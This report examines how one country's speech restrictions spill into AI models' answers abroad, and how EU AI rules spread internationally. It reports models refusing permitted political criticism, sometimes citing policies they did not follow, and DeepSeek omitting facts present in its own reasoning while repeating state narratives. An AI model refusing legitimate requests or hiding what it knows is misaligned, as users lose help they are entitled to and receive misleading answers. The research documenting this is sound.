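Companies build regional variants partly to confine one country's rules to that country, but the rules can still affect users elsewhere. When researchers with an Australian internet address asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer criticising the King of Thailand, the model declined and cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which Australia does not enforce.

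*Spillover* is the effect of one country's restrictions on a model's answers to users in other countries. It can occur without any conflict between governments. Australia permits the flyer and permits a chatbot to refuse it, so Google broke no Australian rule. But the chatbot denied the user an answer that the Australian government had no objection to.

### How to tell whether spillover has occurred

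Suppose a model refuses a share q of some set of requests from users outside the restricting country, and would have refused a share q₀ if the restriction had never existed. The spillover is q − q₀. Nobody can observe q₀ for a commercial model, so researchers substitute various comparisons, each of which has a weakness.

| Comparison | Example | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked about different countries | Oversight Board; Liu and colleagues | Countries differ in how dangerous protest is, as well as in law |
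| One model, asked in different languages | Waight and colleagues | Speakers of a language may favour their government for other reasons |
| Models from different countries | Pan and Xu | Developers differ in data, skill and customers |
| One model, given different extra training text | Waight and colleagues | A small open model may not behave like a large commercial one |

Besides refusals, spillover could include long answers that leave out or distort whatever a foreign government dislikes.

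Restrictions can reach foreign users by at least four routes:

| Route | How it works | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer collects web text that a state has scripted or purged | Finding and rebalancing the text |
| Tuning left in shared weights | The developer trains a model to satisfy one regulator, then offers the same weights abroad | Separate weights for export |
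| Over-cautious respect for foreign law | The model applies the law of the country mentioned in a request, wherever the user is | Training that separates the subject of a request from the user's location |
| Reuse | Another firm builds a product on a restricted model | Testing and retraining by that firm |

### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

The broadest evidence comes from a study the Oversight Board published in July 2026. In March, the Board had put seven requests to ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The requests concerned ten places chosen for contrast. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either lack such laws or rarely use them. Freedom House, a non-governmental organisation that rates political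 freedom, classes the first five as "not free" and the others as "free".

For each place, the Board named four targets, such as the king, a particular politician, the ruling party and the government in general. Two of the seven requests were for criticism of the target, one as a protest flyer and one as a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

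The Board sent every request five times, in English, and collected 13,524 answers. It reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, mostly on American servers, and turned off the optional content filters. Software sorted the answers into refusals and compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time on a separate sample. A flyer that praised its target or was neutral about it counted as a refusal.

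| Type of request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Material about violence | 94% | 92% |

Refusal rates differed between restrictive places and others only for requests for criticism. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between AI models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The estimate is imprecise because it covers only ten places, and its confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 45% for China.

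The average also hides large differences between models. The Board's text gives these rates of refusal for flyers and limericks:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

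Google made both the model that refused 30% of requests about restrictive places and one that refused none. Google is subject to the same laws for both models, so the difference must come from how it built them.

#### What the models gave as reasons

Some refusals cited foreign law, including in the case of the Thai king. DeepSeek-V3 declined to write a flyer criticising the Saudi government, partly because it might break Saudi rules on public discourse and assembly. Other refusals cited danger to the user, and many of Llama 4 Maverick's gave no reason.

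In a few refusals, the model cited policies that it did not follow. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, in one case saying it could not criticise him "or any other political leader". But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III.

The refusals do not closely follow local law. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against President Erdoğan. Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the critical requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. A model that applied local law would have refused more requests about Erdoğan and fewer about Taiwan. The models may have learned to treat certain subjects as delicate, and Taiwan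 is delicate mainly because China claims it.

#### Opinions about governments

When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting governments in permissive places, but also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against governments in restrictive ones. Their answers about whether a government had done a good job did not differ significantly between the two groups of places.

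Many of the answers about protest seem to be safety advice, although they look like deference to authoritarian governments. The Board read the reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Of 232 answers against protesting in restrictive places, 133 came with reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive places. Llama 4 Maverick advised against supporting any restrictive government on which it gave an opinion, usually citing human rights, and also found no good reasons to protest against many of the same authorities.

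DeepSeek's models showed a clearer preference. DeepSeek-V3 favoured China's authorities in all 60 of its usable responses, DeepSeek-R1 in 84% of 56, and Grok 4 Fast in 2% of 60. Models that rarely refuse to give opinions supplied most of the answers, so the overall findings on opinions depend heavily on a few products.

#### What the study cannot show

The Oversight Board could not establish what caused the refusals. Suzor, one of the Board members who led the research, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

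The wording of the flyer request makes the causes harder to separate. It began "There is a protest in", then named the place, and did not mention Australia. A model could reasonably have inferred that the flyer was meant for Riyadh, where handing it out might lead to prison. The Board plausibly argues that demonstrators in Brisbane might get less help with a protest against China or Saudi Arabia, but it did not test a request that mentioned Brisbane. The limerick request is the better test of spillover because it did not place anyone in the country concerned. The models refused limericks less often than flyers.

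The results also apply only to the versions available in March 2026, several of which already had successors. They do not show how the models behave for users inside the restrictive countries, in languages other than English, or in consumer apps, which add their own instructions and filters.

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust whose trustees are separate from the company. The Board says Meta had no role in the research. One of the ten models was Meta's and the other nine were its competitors', so readers have some reason to look for favouritism. The published figures don't suggest any, since Meta's model, Llama 4 Maverick, had one of the widest gaps between permissive and restrictive places.

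### State media in training data

Waight and colleagues traced the training-data route most fully, in six linked studies. Across all subjects, they estimated that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a public training collection match text the state scripts or curates. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded official sites would still leave most of the material in, because other pages had copied it.

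The companies do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models instead, giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that those phrases were in their training data.

The experiment with Llama 2 comes closest to showing cause and effect, because the researchers changed the training text themselves. They trained copies of the model on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar events, and on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the largest effect. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

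Training on simplified Chinese text also shifted answers in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, less strongly, Korean, which share some written characters with it. Someone in Tokyo asking a question in Japanese could therefore get an answer influenced by Chinese propaganda.

Commercial models show the pattern this route would produce. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same political questions, with the answers translated to hide their original language. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% on questions unrelated to China. The researchers then examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This result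 is a correlation, but it matters for emigrants. A Vietnamese speaker living under French law in Paris may still get answers that reflect Vietnam's control of its press.

Many of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. When the article came out in 2026, the team used newer models to repeat the tests of memorised phrases, the comparisons between Chinese and English, and the tests covering the 37 countries. The results were similar.

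State media may have even more influence in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, and estimates that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. It also finds that the articles can influence a chatbot that searches them while answering. A developer could therefore remove state media from the training data and still have it affect the chatbot's answers through search.

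Laws that restrict speech also change training data by removing opposing views. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gives the example of Russia's restrictions on "LGBT propaganda" and says they make Russian web pages on the subject disproportionately likely to reflect the state's view. TildeOpen's developers responded by filtering Russian text on certain topics. Filtering reduces one government's influence, but the developer must decide which opinions count as propaganda.

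### Tuning for one market that stays in the weights

Training data cannot easily explain why Chinese models refuse so many more political questions than foreign models. If it were the main cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu did find more refusals in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. None of the five foreign models refused more than 2.8% of the political questions in Chinese. The gap between the two groups also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese developers had restricted particular subjects.

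The study also found that about 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models scored for accuracy. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. A foreign student who had never heard of Liu would have less reason to suspect censorship after that answer than after a refusal.

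Liu and colleagues asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented place. They changed only the place names and the word for the government, to isolate the effect of the location.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developed in China | 86.1% refused | 24.0% | 28.5% |
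| Four developed in the United States | 22.9% refused | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When researchers substituted Chinese cities, it directed the user to official channels. The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, so refusals were not limited to requests that opposed it.

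The American models' rate of 22.9% is more surprising, because China's filing rules cannot directly explain it. Three of the four, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are newer than the models in the Board's study. Training data or excessive caution could be responsible, but the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Informal pressure on the companies is also possible, though the results contain no evidence of it.

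CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, tested whether China's restrictions also affect answers about other countries. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to Chinese official messages in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. Kimi's answer about Australia's view of the international order, for example, soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM switched much less often. The country in the question made little difference, except for Taiwan. Even a question about food in Taiwan could produce a statement that the island belongs to China.

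This result seems to contradict that of Liu and colleagues, who found that naming China made a very large difference, but the two tests measured different things. A request for help with a petition in Canada poses no threat to the Chinese government, whereas a question about Canadian press freedom contains words that a Chinese developer may have trained its model to handle carefully. CEIAS's results are also less certain because it ran each question only once and had another AI model score the answers.

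#### Apps and downloadable weights

Researchers can tell whether a restriction is in the weights by comparing a company's app with a copy of the model on their own computer. The copy runs without the company's filters, so any restriction that remains must come from the weights or from instructions the researchers supplied. CEIAS reports that the study R1dacted examined local copies of DeepSeek-R1 in this way and found censorship in the model as well as in the product. CEIAS also describes research by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, who found sensitive facts in DeepSeek's internal reasoning that its final answers omitted or reworded. In those cases the model had evidently learned the facts, so a gap in its training data cannot explain the omissions.

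The US government reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek. In September 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI is NIST's centre for testing AI. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, on one set of questions DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, while the American models did so in 2% to 3%. A fourfold ratio can therefore mean a rather small difference for someone who writes in English.

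The evaluator was not neutral, and the American commerce secretary presented its results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But independent researchers found differences in the same direction, and CAISI's later work shows that the problem varies a good deal. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025), the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's earlier ones because CAISI had since enlarged its set of questions.

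It is still unclear how much asking in English protects a user from these restrictions. CEIAS found that, on the ten worst topics, official Chinese messages replaced the answer in 24% of English responses and 59% of Mandarin ones, which fits CAISI's results. Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap between the languages when they counted refusals. This may be partly because a count of refusals misses evasive answers. Liu and colleagues found that 23% of the Chinese models' political answers in Chinese evaded the request without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English.

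### Reuse in other companies' products

Companies that build on a freely downloadable model can spread its restrictions even if they had no part in setting them. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, the practical advantages of open weights can outweigh a small gap in performance for many applications. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's report that autumn.

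Suppose a travel company in Madrid builds an assistant on a model subject to Chinese restrictions. Its customers see only the company's name and have no reason to expect those restrictions. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for advice on visiting the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. The company might discover a refusal like this only when a customer complained.

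The effects may extend to work unrelated to politics. CEIAS cites research by the security firm CrowdStrike, in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Politically sensitive details in the request, such as the code's intended use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%.

There is less evidence about finished products than about the models they are built on. Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen, but these concerns are not measurements of how restricted its answers are. The company that builds a product can also retrain the model, add its own instructions or have it search reliable sources, and any of these may weaken the original restriction. Restrictions can carry over when a model is reused, but how much of them reaches customers probably varies by product.

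### What this means for an approval limited to one country

The studies all find that political restrictions, or something very like them, affect users whom the restricting government does not claim to regulate. They also find that the effect varies by model and subject. It is often stronger in the restricting country's language. Training data is the best-supported cause, because changing it in an experiment also changed the answers. The evidence that deliberate tuning is a cause is strong but indirect.

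An approval that legally applies in only one country can therefore still affect users elsewhere. Whether it does depends partly on how the government tests. China's 90% pass mark applies to unfiltered output, which pushes developers to build restrictions into the model itself. If a developer then publishes the same weights worldwide, users elsewhere get restrictions that the developer needed only for its Chinese service. A government that wanted its requirement to apply only at home could let companies comply by using a local filter. The developer could also keep a second set of weights for export, but it would then have to train and test two models.

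Other governments cannot rely on developers to disclose all this. American agencies may ask vendors about changes made to comply with foreign regulation. That question would cover deliberate tuning for China, but not state media accidentally included in the training data or unintended caution in the model's answers. To find those, an agency would have to test the model on foreign politics, preferably in several languages and with paired requests like those of Liu and colleagues.

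The Oversight Board directs its recommendations at the companies, which it says have a duty to respect human rights under United Nations principles. It wants them to:

- disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training to use
- publish a policy for government demands that conflict with international human rights law
- tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer, and name the country and the restriction
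- look for restrictions that a model has learned unintentionally, report them and correct them
- give business and government customers standard documents about the model's safeguards and risks

The first three recommendations would work best against deliberate restrictions, because a company knows what a government asked for and what it changed in response. They would help less when the cause is training data, because a company cannot name the law behind a refusal if it does not know why the model refused. A guess generated by the model may mislead the user further. The fourth recommendation matters most for unintended spillover, and a company could start on it by running the Board's test before each release.

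Correcting the problems such a test finds may be harder than it looks, because a developer that reduces refusals of every kind could end up with a model that writes critical limericks but also argues for assassination. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote every critical flyer and limerick the Board requested, but they also complied most often with requests for violent material. When asked to justify violence against the authorities, Gemini 3 Flash did so 46% of the time.

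## The Brussels effect: when one region's rules become everyone's

One country's restrictions can reach foreign users by accident, through training data or careless tuning, or because a company decides that a single strict product costs less than several local ones. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford described this second route, arguing that the EU was exporting its standards to the rest of the world without needing international institutions or other nations' cooperation.

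The *Brussels effect* is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. It is *de facto* when firms apply EU rules in countries that do not require them, and *de jure* when other states write similar rules into their own law. The EU's 2018 privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had both effects. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users two of the GDPR's main rights, to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. Six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had adopted similar rules. The de facto form can lead to the de jure one, because a company that already follows EU rules has a reason to lobby for its local competitors to face them too.

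### Bradford's five conditions

In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) lists five conditions that must all hold for a government's rules to spread abroad: a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict rules, a target that cannot move away, and a product that is costly to split into regional versions. She developed them for goods, privacy and competition law, and some apply to a model's values better than others.

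Few global companies can afford to give up the EU's consumers. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more in 2022. But a large market can spread its rules this way only if foreign companies can enter it, and Bradford thinks China would have to open its market properly before its rules could do the same. Apple has little reason to apply Chinese content rules to its own models worldwide when Alibaba's model will answer many requests from Apple's Chinese users.

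Regulatory capacity means having institutions that can write workable rules and punish breaches. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) credits the EU with decades of experience in product safety, which it could transfer to AI. That experience is less useful for judging a chatbot's outlook, because inspectors can measure how fast a toy burns but have no comparable measure of whether an account of a civil war is fair. China has more practice at testing political answers, through its question banks and official tests.

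The rules must also be stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise companies would already comply. The EU is strict about sexual images of people who have not consented, but it has no rule on how a chatbot should describe a president, so the Brussels effect does not apply to that subject.

The fourth condition concerns whether people can escape the rules. Bradford contrasts investors, who can move their capital when regulation becomes a burden, with consumers, who mostly stay where they are. The AI Act also applies when people in the EU use a system's output, even if the provider is elsewhere. Almada and Radu describe a partial escape within the Act, which sometimes lets a provider declare that its own system is not high-risk without asking an outside assessor. A European who dislikes the compliant chatbot's values can also escape them by downloading an open model and running it at home.

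Bradford gives the most weight to the fifth condition, that the company finds it hard or unprofitable to make separate versions. The obstacle may be legal, since two companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe. It may also be technical, as when engineers have built one privacy standard into the whole product, or come from economies of scale. A company may also be unwilling to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better protection.

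A company can easily divide an AI system's values by region if a local instruction or filter is enough to change them, but not if it has to change the weights. Almada and Radu note that most AI companies build on models from a few large suppliers. A small firm in Toronto cannot easily make a non-European version of a model that its supplier trained to European standards. Still, easy local adaptation weakens the theory. Bradford warned in 2021 that technologies such as geo-blocking, which restricts a service by location, could make products easier to divide, and a system prompt that varies by country does much the same for a chatbot.

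### The firm's choice in numbers

Siegmann and Anderljung turn the last condition into a comparison of profits. Suppose a company has decided to stay in the strict region and already makes a compliant version. It earns more by selling that version everywhere if

Rₛ − Vₛ > Rₒ − Vₒ − F − D

Here Rₛ is the revenue from selling the strict version outside the region, and Vₛ is the compliance cost that grows with those sales. Rₒ and Vₒ are the same quantities for an ordinary version. F is the fixed cost of making the ordinary version comply with other countries' rules, and D is the cost of maintaining a second product.

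In this invented example, which leaves out V and F for simplicity, a chatbot company earns 5 billion a year outside the strict region, and a second version would cost 20 million a year.

| Outside revenue lost by applying the strict rule worldwide | Loss per year | Cost of a second version | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10 million | 20 million | One version |
| 0.4% | 20 million | 20 million | No difference |
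| 1% | 50 million | 20 million | Two versions |

The company will therefore apply a rule worldwide if few customers notice it, but keep it within its region if it would drive away even 1% of them. This depends heavily on what the second version costs. If a local instruction costing 500,000 a year were enough, running two versions would be cheaper as soon as the strict rule lost the company more than 0.01% of its revenue from outside the region.

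Several strict governments create more pressure for a single version than one does. If ten countries each required a separate product costing 20 million a year, the company could save 200 million a year with one model that satisfied them all, and would accept losing up to 4% of the same revenue for that saving.

The strict version can also bring a gain instead of a loss, because some customers may prefer it. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that AI companies cannot create enough trust by themselves and benefit when a government vouches for their products. This is plausible for a hospital buying diagnostic software, but much less so for a novelist whose chatbot now avoids writing about violence.

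### Why the theory needs nested requirements

Siegmann and Anderljung explicitly assume, for simplicity, that a product that complies with EU rules automatically complies with everyone else's. In the terms used earlier, the requirements are nested. They accept that incompatible rules elsewhere would undermine the effect. For many products the assumption is harmless, since a toy with less lead in its paint is legal wherever more lead is allowed.

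The Brussels effect fails for crossing requirements. If two states each require a chatbot to describe the same island as their own, neither rule is stricter, so Bradford's prediction that "the more stringent regulator prevails" does not apply. Now suppose 300 million of the invented company's outside revenue comes from the second claimant, which bans any chatbot that says the island belongs to the first. If the company sold only a version that follows the first claimant's rule, it would lose all 300 million, so it will pay 20 million for a second version.

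If both governments accept a refusal, the company could still sell one version that declines to discuss the island. But no government chose that outcome, and the chatbot would become less useful with each country added.

Some value requirements spread beyond the region that sets them. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the large technology companies applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide. American law allowed platforms to remove such posts but didn't require it, so companies could satisfy both by following the stricter European rule. Compatible requirements can later come into conflict. When the chairman of the FTC warned companies in 2025 against applying foreign speech rules to Americans, he was threatening to make it impossible for them to comply with both American and European requirements by following the European rule worldwide.

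Having the strictest rules is not enough either. China's rules on online speech are stricter than Europe's in many respects, yet Bradford observes that Western companies have not adopted them, because these companies want customers to associate them with European values. In the formula, a worldwide ban on criticising the Chinese government would make Rₛ collapse.

The table sorts some common AI rules by these two tests. The ratings are judgments.

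| Requirement | Relation to other countries' rules | Ease of making separate versions | Spread through companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Nested, since other governments rarely object to better records | Easy, but with little to gain | Likely |
| Tests for severe risks | Mostly nested | Hard, because the tests concern the shared weights | Likely |
| Notices that content comes from AI | Mostly nested | Easy | Partial |
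| Ban on sexual images of real people without consent | Nested in most countries | Moderate | Fairly likely |
| Correction of bias in hiring tools | Nested, unless another government treats the correction as distortion | Moderate | Uncertain |
| Required positions on national politics or history | Often crossing | Easy with instructions, harder in the weights | Unlikely |

The two rules most likely to spread require a company to keep records and look for risks. They hardly regulate a system's values, although a risk test may uncover a bias that the developer then corrects for everyone. The Brussels effect will do little to help a government get its political outlook adopted abroad.

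### The forecast of 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, and based it on the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act. They expected both forms of the Brussels effect for parts of the law.

The de facto effect seemed most likely for high-risk products, which the Commission expected to make up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Medical devices, some systems for managing workers and some legal software were strong candidates. Credit scoring and government systems were weaker candidates, because companies tend to build them for one country. Outright bans would probably not spread, since a company can withdraw a prohibited product from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere.

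For the general models behind chatbots, whether a company would apply one region's rules everywhere depended largely on how early in development it had to make the change. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for differences that begin in a system's foundations, such as a model's first training. The company would then have to maintain two models in parallel, which gives it a reason to use a single compliant model everywhere. It could add a disclaimer to the start of conversations in one region without maintaining a second model.

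One-off costs also favour a worldwide version, because a company that has paid them for Europe pays nothing more to use the result in Brazil. The Commission estimated that its draft would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, which it called a theoretical maximum, while a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. Companies would pay much of this only once.

Alex Engler's *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also published in 2022, by Brookings, predicted only a limited Brussels effect. According to Crum's summary, Engler expected companies to vary a good deal in how far they could avoid the requirements or separate their European business from the rest.

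### Companies that cite the Act

The central part of the forecast remains untested because the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. The best-known evidence so far concerns what companies write about the Act. In 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed public disclosures from 2,973 companies around the world. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU. The Foundation described this as evidence of a Brussels effect that was "not yet broad-based" but significant.

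The numbers behind the percentage are small. Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those, about 205 companies, referred to the Act. About 96 of the 205 were outside the EU, or roughly 3% of the whole sample. About 34 of those 96, or 35%, were American.

The 47% also depends on which companies were in the sample. If, say, 80% had been based outside the EU, then about 18% of the EU companies would have cited the Act, compared with 4% of the others. The 47% would then mainly show that EU companies pay more attention to EU law.

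A citation also doesn't show that a company is following the Act voluntarily. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow it, but also that it covers any organisation whose AI people use in the EU. Nagrath, who works for a think tank critical of the Act, likewise writes in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) that it binds any provider whose models or systems reach users in the bloc. A Californian company with German customers may therefore cite the Act because it is legally required to follow it. In *EU AI Act: Will there be Brussels effect(s)?*, Greenleaf distinguishes this extraterritorial application from the other ways EU standards spread. To find a de facto effect, researchers would have to look at what the Californian company sells outside the EU, for example in Texas.

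The disclosures show some signs of changed practice. Non-EU companies that cited the Act did better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight and openness about data. But only 12.4% of all the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to carry it out. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article about the same data, warns that influence is not the same as impact. None of the practices measured concerns how a model answers a contested question.

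Hajdari finds that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in order to keep their access to the European market. If a company tests a set of weights for Europe and sells the same weights in Canada, Canadians benefit when it fixes a fault in the weights, but not when it fixes the fault with a filter that only Europeans get.

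The Brussels Times reports that some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services or making special versions for Europe. It names no products, and neither these cases nor the late arrival of Apple's new Siri in Europe is known to have involved a model's values. When a company withholds a feature in Europe because of EU law, the product stays the same for everyone else.

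### Governments that copied the Act, and those that did not

The AI Act's de jure effect has been weaker than the GDPR's. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an analysis from about 2025 by the Center for European Policy Analysis, found few imitators. Peru had passed two laws that echoed the Act, and Norway was bringing the Act itself into national law. Similar bills in Canada and Brazil were stuck or uncertain. Australia, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had chosen lighter approaches.

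South Korea adopted only parts of the EU's approach. Its AI Basic Act of December 2024 uses the European language of risk and transparency, but developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review and do not need an outside audit before launch. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000, whereas the EU's Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

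Vietnam's 2025 law combines an EU-style conformity assessment with respect for Vietnamese cultural values. A government can evidently adopt the EU's procedure and use it to apply its own values.

CEPA blames the Act's complexity and the high cost of complying before a product has earned anything. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (Mok, 2025) adds a reason directly related to values. Many governments now want national language models trained on their own languages and cultures. A company that builds a model for one country has no worldwide product to apply EU rules to, and its government has less reason to adopt foreign rules.

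The EU has meanwhile become less sure of its own law. Amendments in 2026 delayed the high-risk rules, which EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes as streamlining. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendments more cosmetic than real and thinks they mainly gave Brussels more time.

If Raposo is right, the Act will be nearly as strict as before once it applies. The delay still matters, because Siegmann and Anderljung counted moving first among the reasons others would copy the EU. Governments deciding now know that the EU postponed its high-risk rules and cannot see how those rules work in practice.

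Other governments have sometimes acted before the EU. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over sexual deepfakes six months before the EU adopted its own ban, so they were not following Brussels. Crum's alternative to Bradford's theory, *experimentalist governance*, fits this sequence better. In this account, governments facing the same uncertain problem try different measures, watch one another and copy selectively, and no single government sets the rule. Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, likewise concludes that the EU's approach is neither unavoidable nor a gold standard, though other countries can learn from it.

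### How success could narrow EU policy

Almada and Radu think the Act will probably have some Brussels effect, but that this could weaken the values the EU hopes to promote.

Their argument starts from the EU's limited powers. The EU can legislate only where its member states have authorised it to, and protecting fundamental rights is not a sufficient basis by itself. It therefore passed the AI Act as a single-market law modelled on product safety. Safety engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying a harm's likelihood by its severity. This works for a machine that may injure its operator, but less well for harm to someone's rights, which may be hard to quantify or may build up from many small wrongs.

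Suppose a careers chatbot steers girls slightly away from engineering. Each answer is defensible and does almost no harm, so checking answers individually may reveal nothing wrong, but the effect over a million conversations could be large.

The Act also relies largely on developers and private standards bodies to turn its broad principles into technical requirements. Almada and Radu expect principles that are hard to express in software to get less attention. If companies apply the standards worldwide, customers may assume that a product with European approval respects their rights in general, although the assessors examined only what their method covered. Governments with little technical expertise may copy the same gaps into their own laws.

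A treaty could have filled some of those gaps. When Almada and Radu wrote, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, was negotiating a convention on AI. Its draft applied principles such as equality, dignity and privacy to all the AI activities it covered, whereas the Act applies most of its duties to only a few categories of AI system. The EU instructed its negotiators to push for a text compatible with the Act. Almada and Radu thought the EU was putting the spread of its method ahead of the values the method was meant to serve.

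The argument is convincing about standards that companies apply worldwide, where a certificate can easily create false confidence, but less convincing about legislation. Other states do not share the EU's limits and can protect rights directly, as Almada and Radu acknowledge when they call this version of the side effect less likely. According to CEPA, Switzerland chose to adopt the Council of Europe's convention by changing existing laws instead of copying the Act, so the treaty remained a real alternative. The Act's rules on general-purpose AI also cover risks to fundamental rights.

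Critics outside Europe object to the spread of EU rules. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) complains that these rules reach other countries without democratic participation by the people affected or regard for local conditions. The complaint is fair when applied to a model's values. When a company applies a European standard in Kenya to save money, no Kenyan institution has approved it, so it cannot count as ratified there.

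### Chinese requirements and open models

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a comparable "Beijing effect" unlikely among foreign companies, which often already made separate products for China. But they thought China's rules might still spread if Chinese companies exported products built to them, or if governments that shared the Communist Party's aims copied its laws.

In 2022, exports looked like a minor route for Chinese rules to spread abroad, when the dominant Chinese technology companies operated mostly at home. Open models have since made this route much more important, as the rapid growth in downloads of DeepSeek suggests. China's tests lead developers to train restrictions into the weights, so an unrestricted export version would be expensive (a high D). A developer that gives its weights away also loses little direct revenue if some foreign users dislike the restrictions (a small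 difference between Rₒ and Rₛ). Releasing one version is therefore more profitable, which helps to explain why foreign users get the restrictions too.

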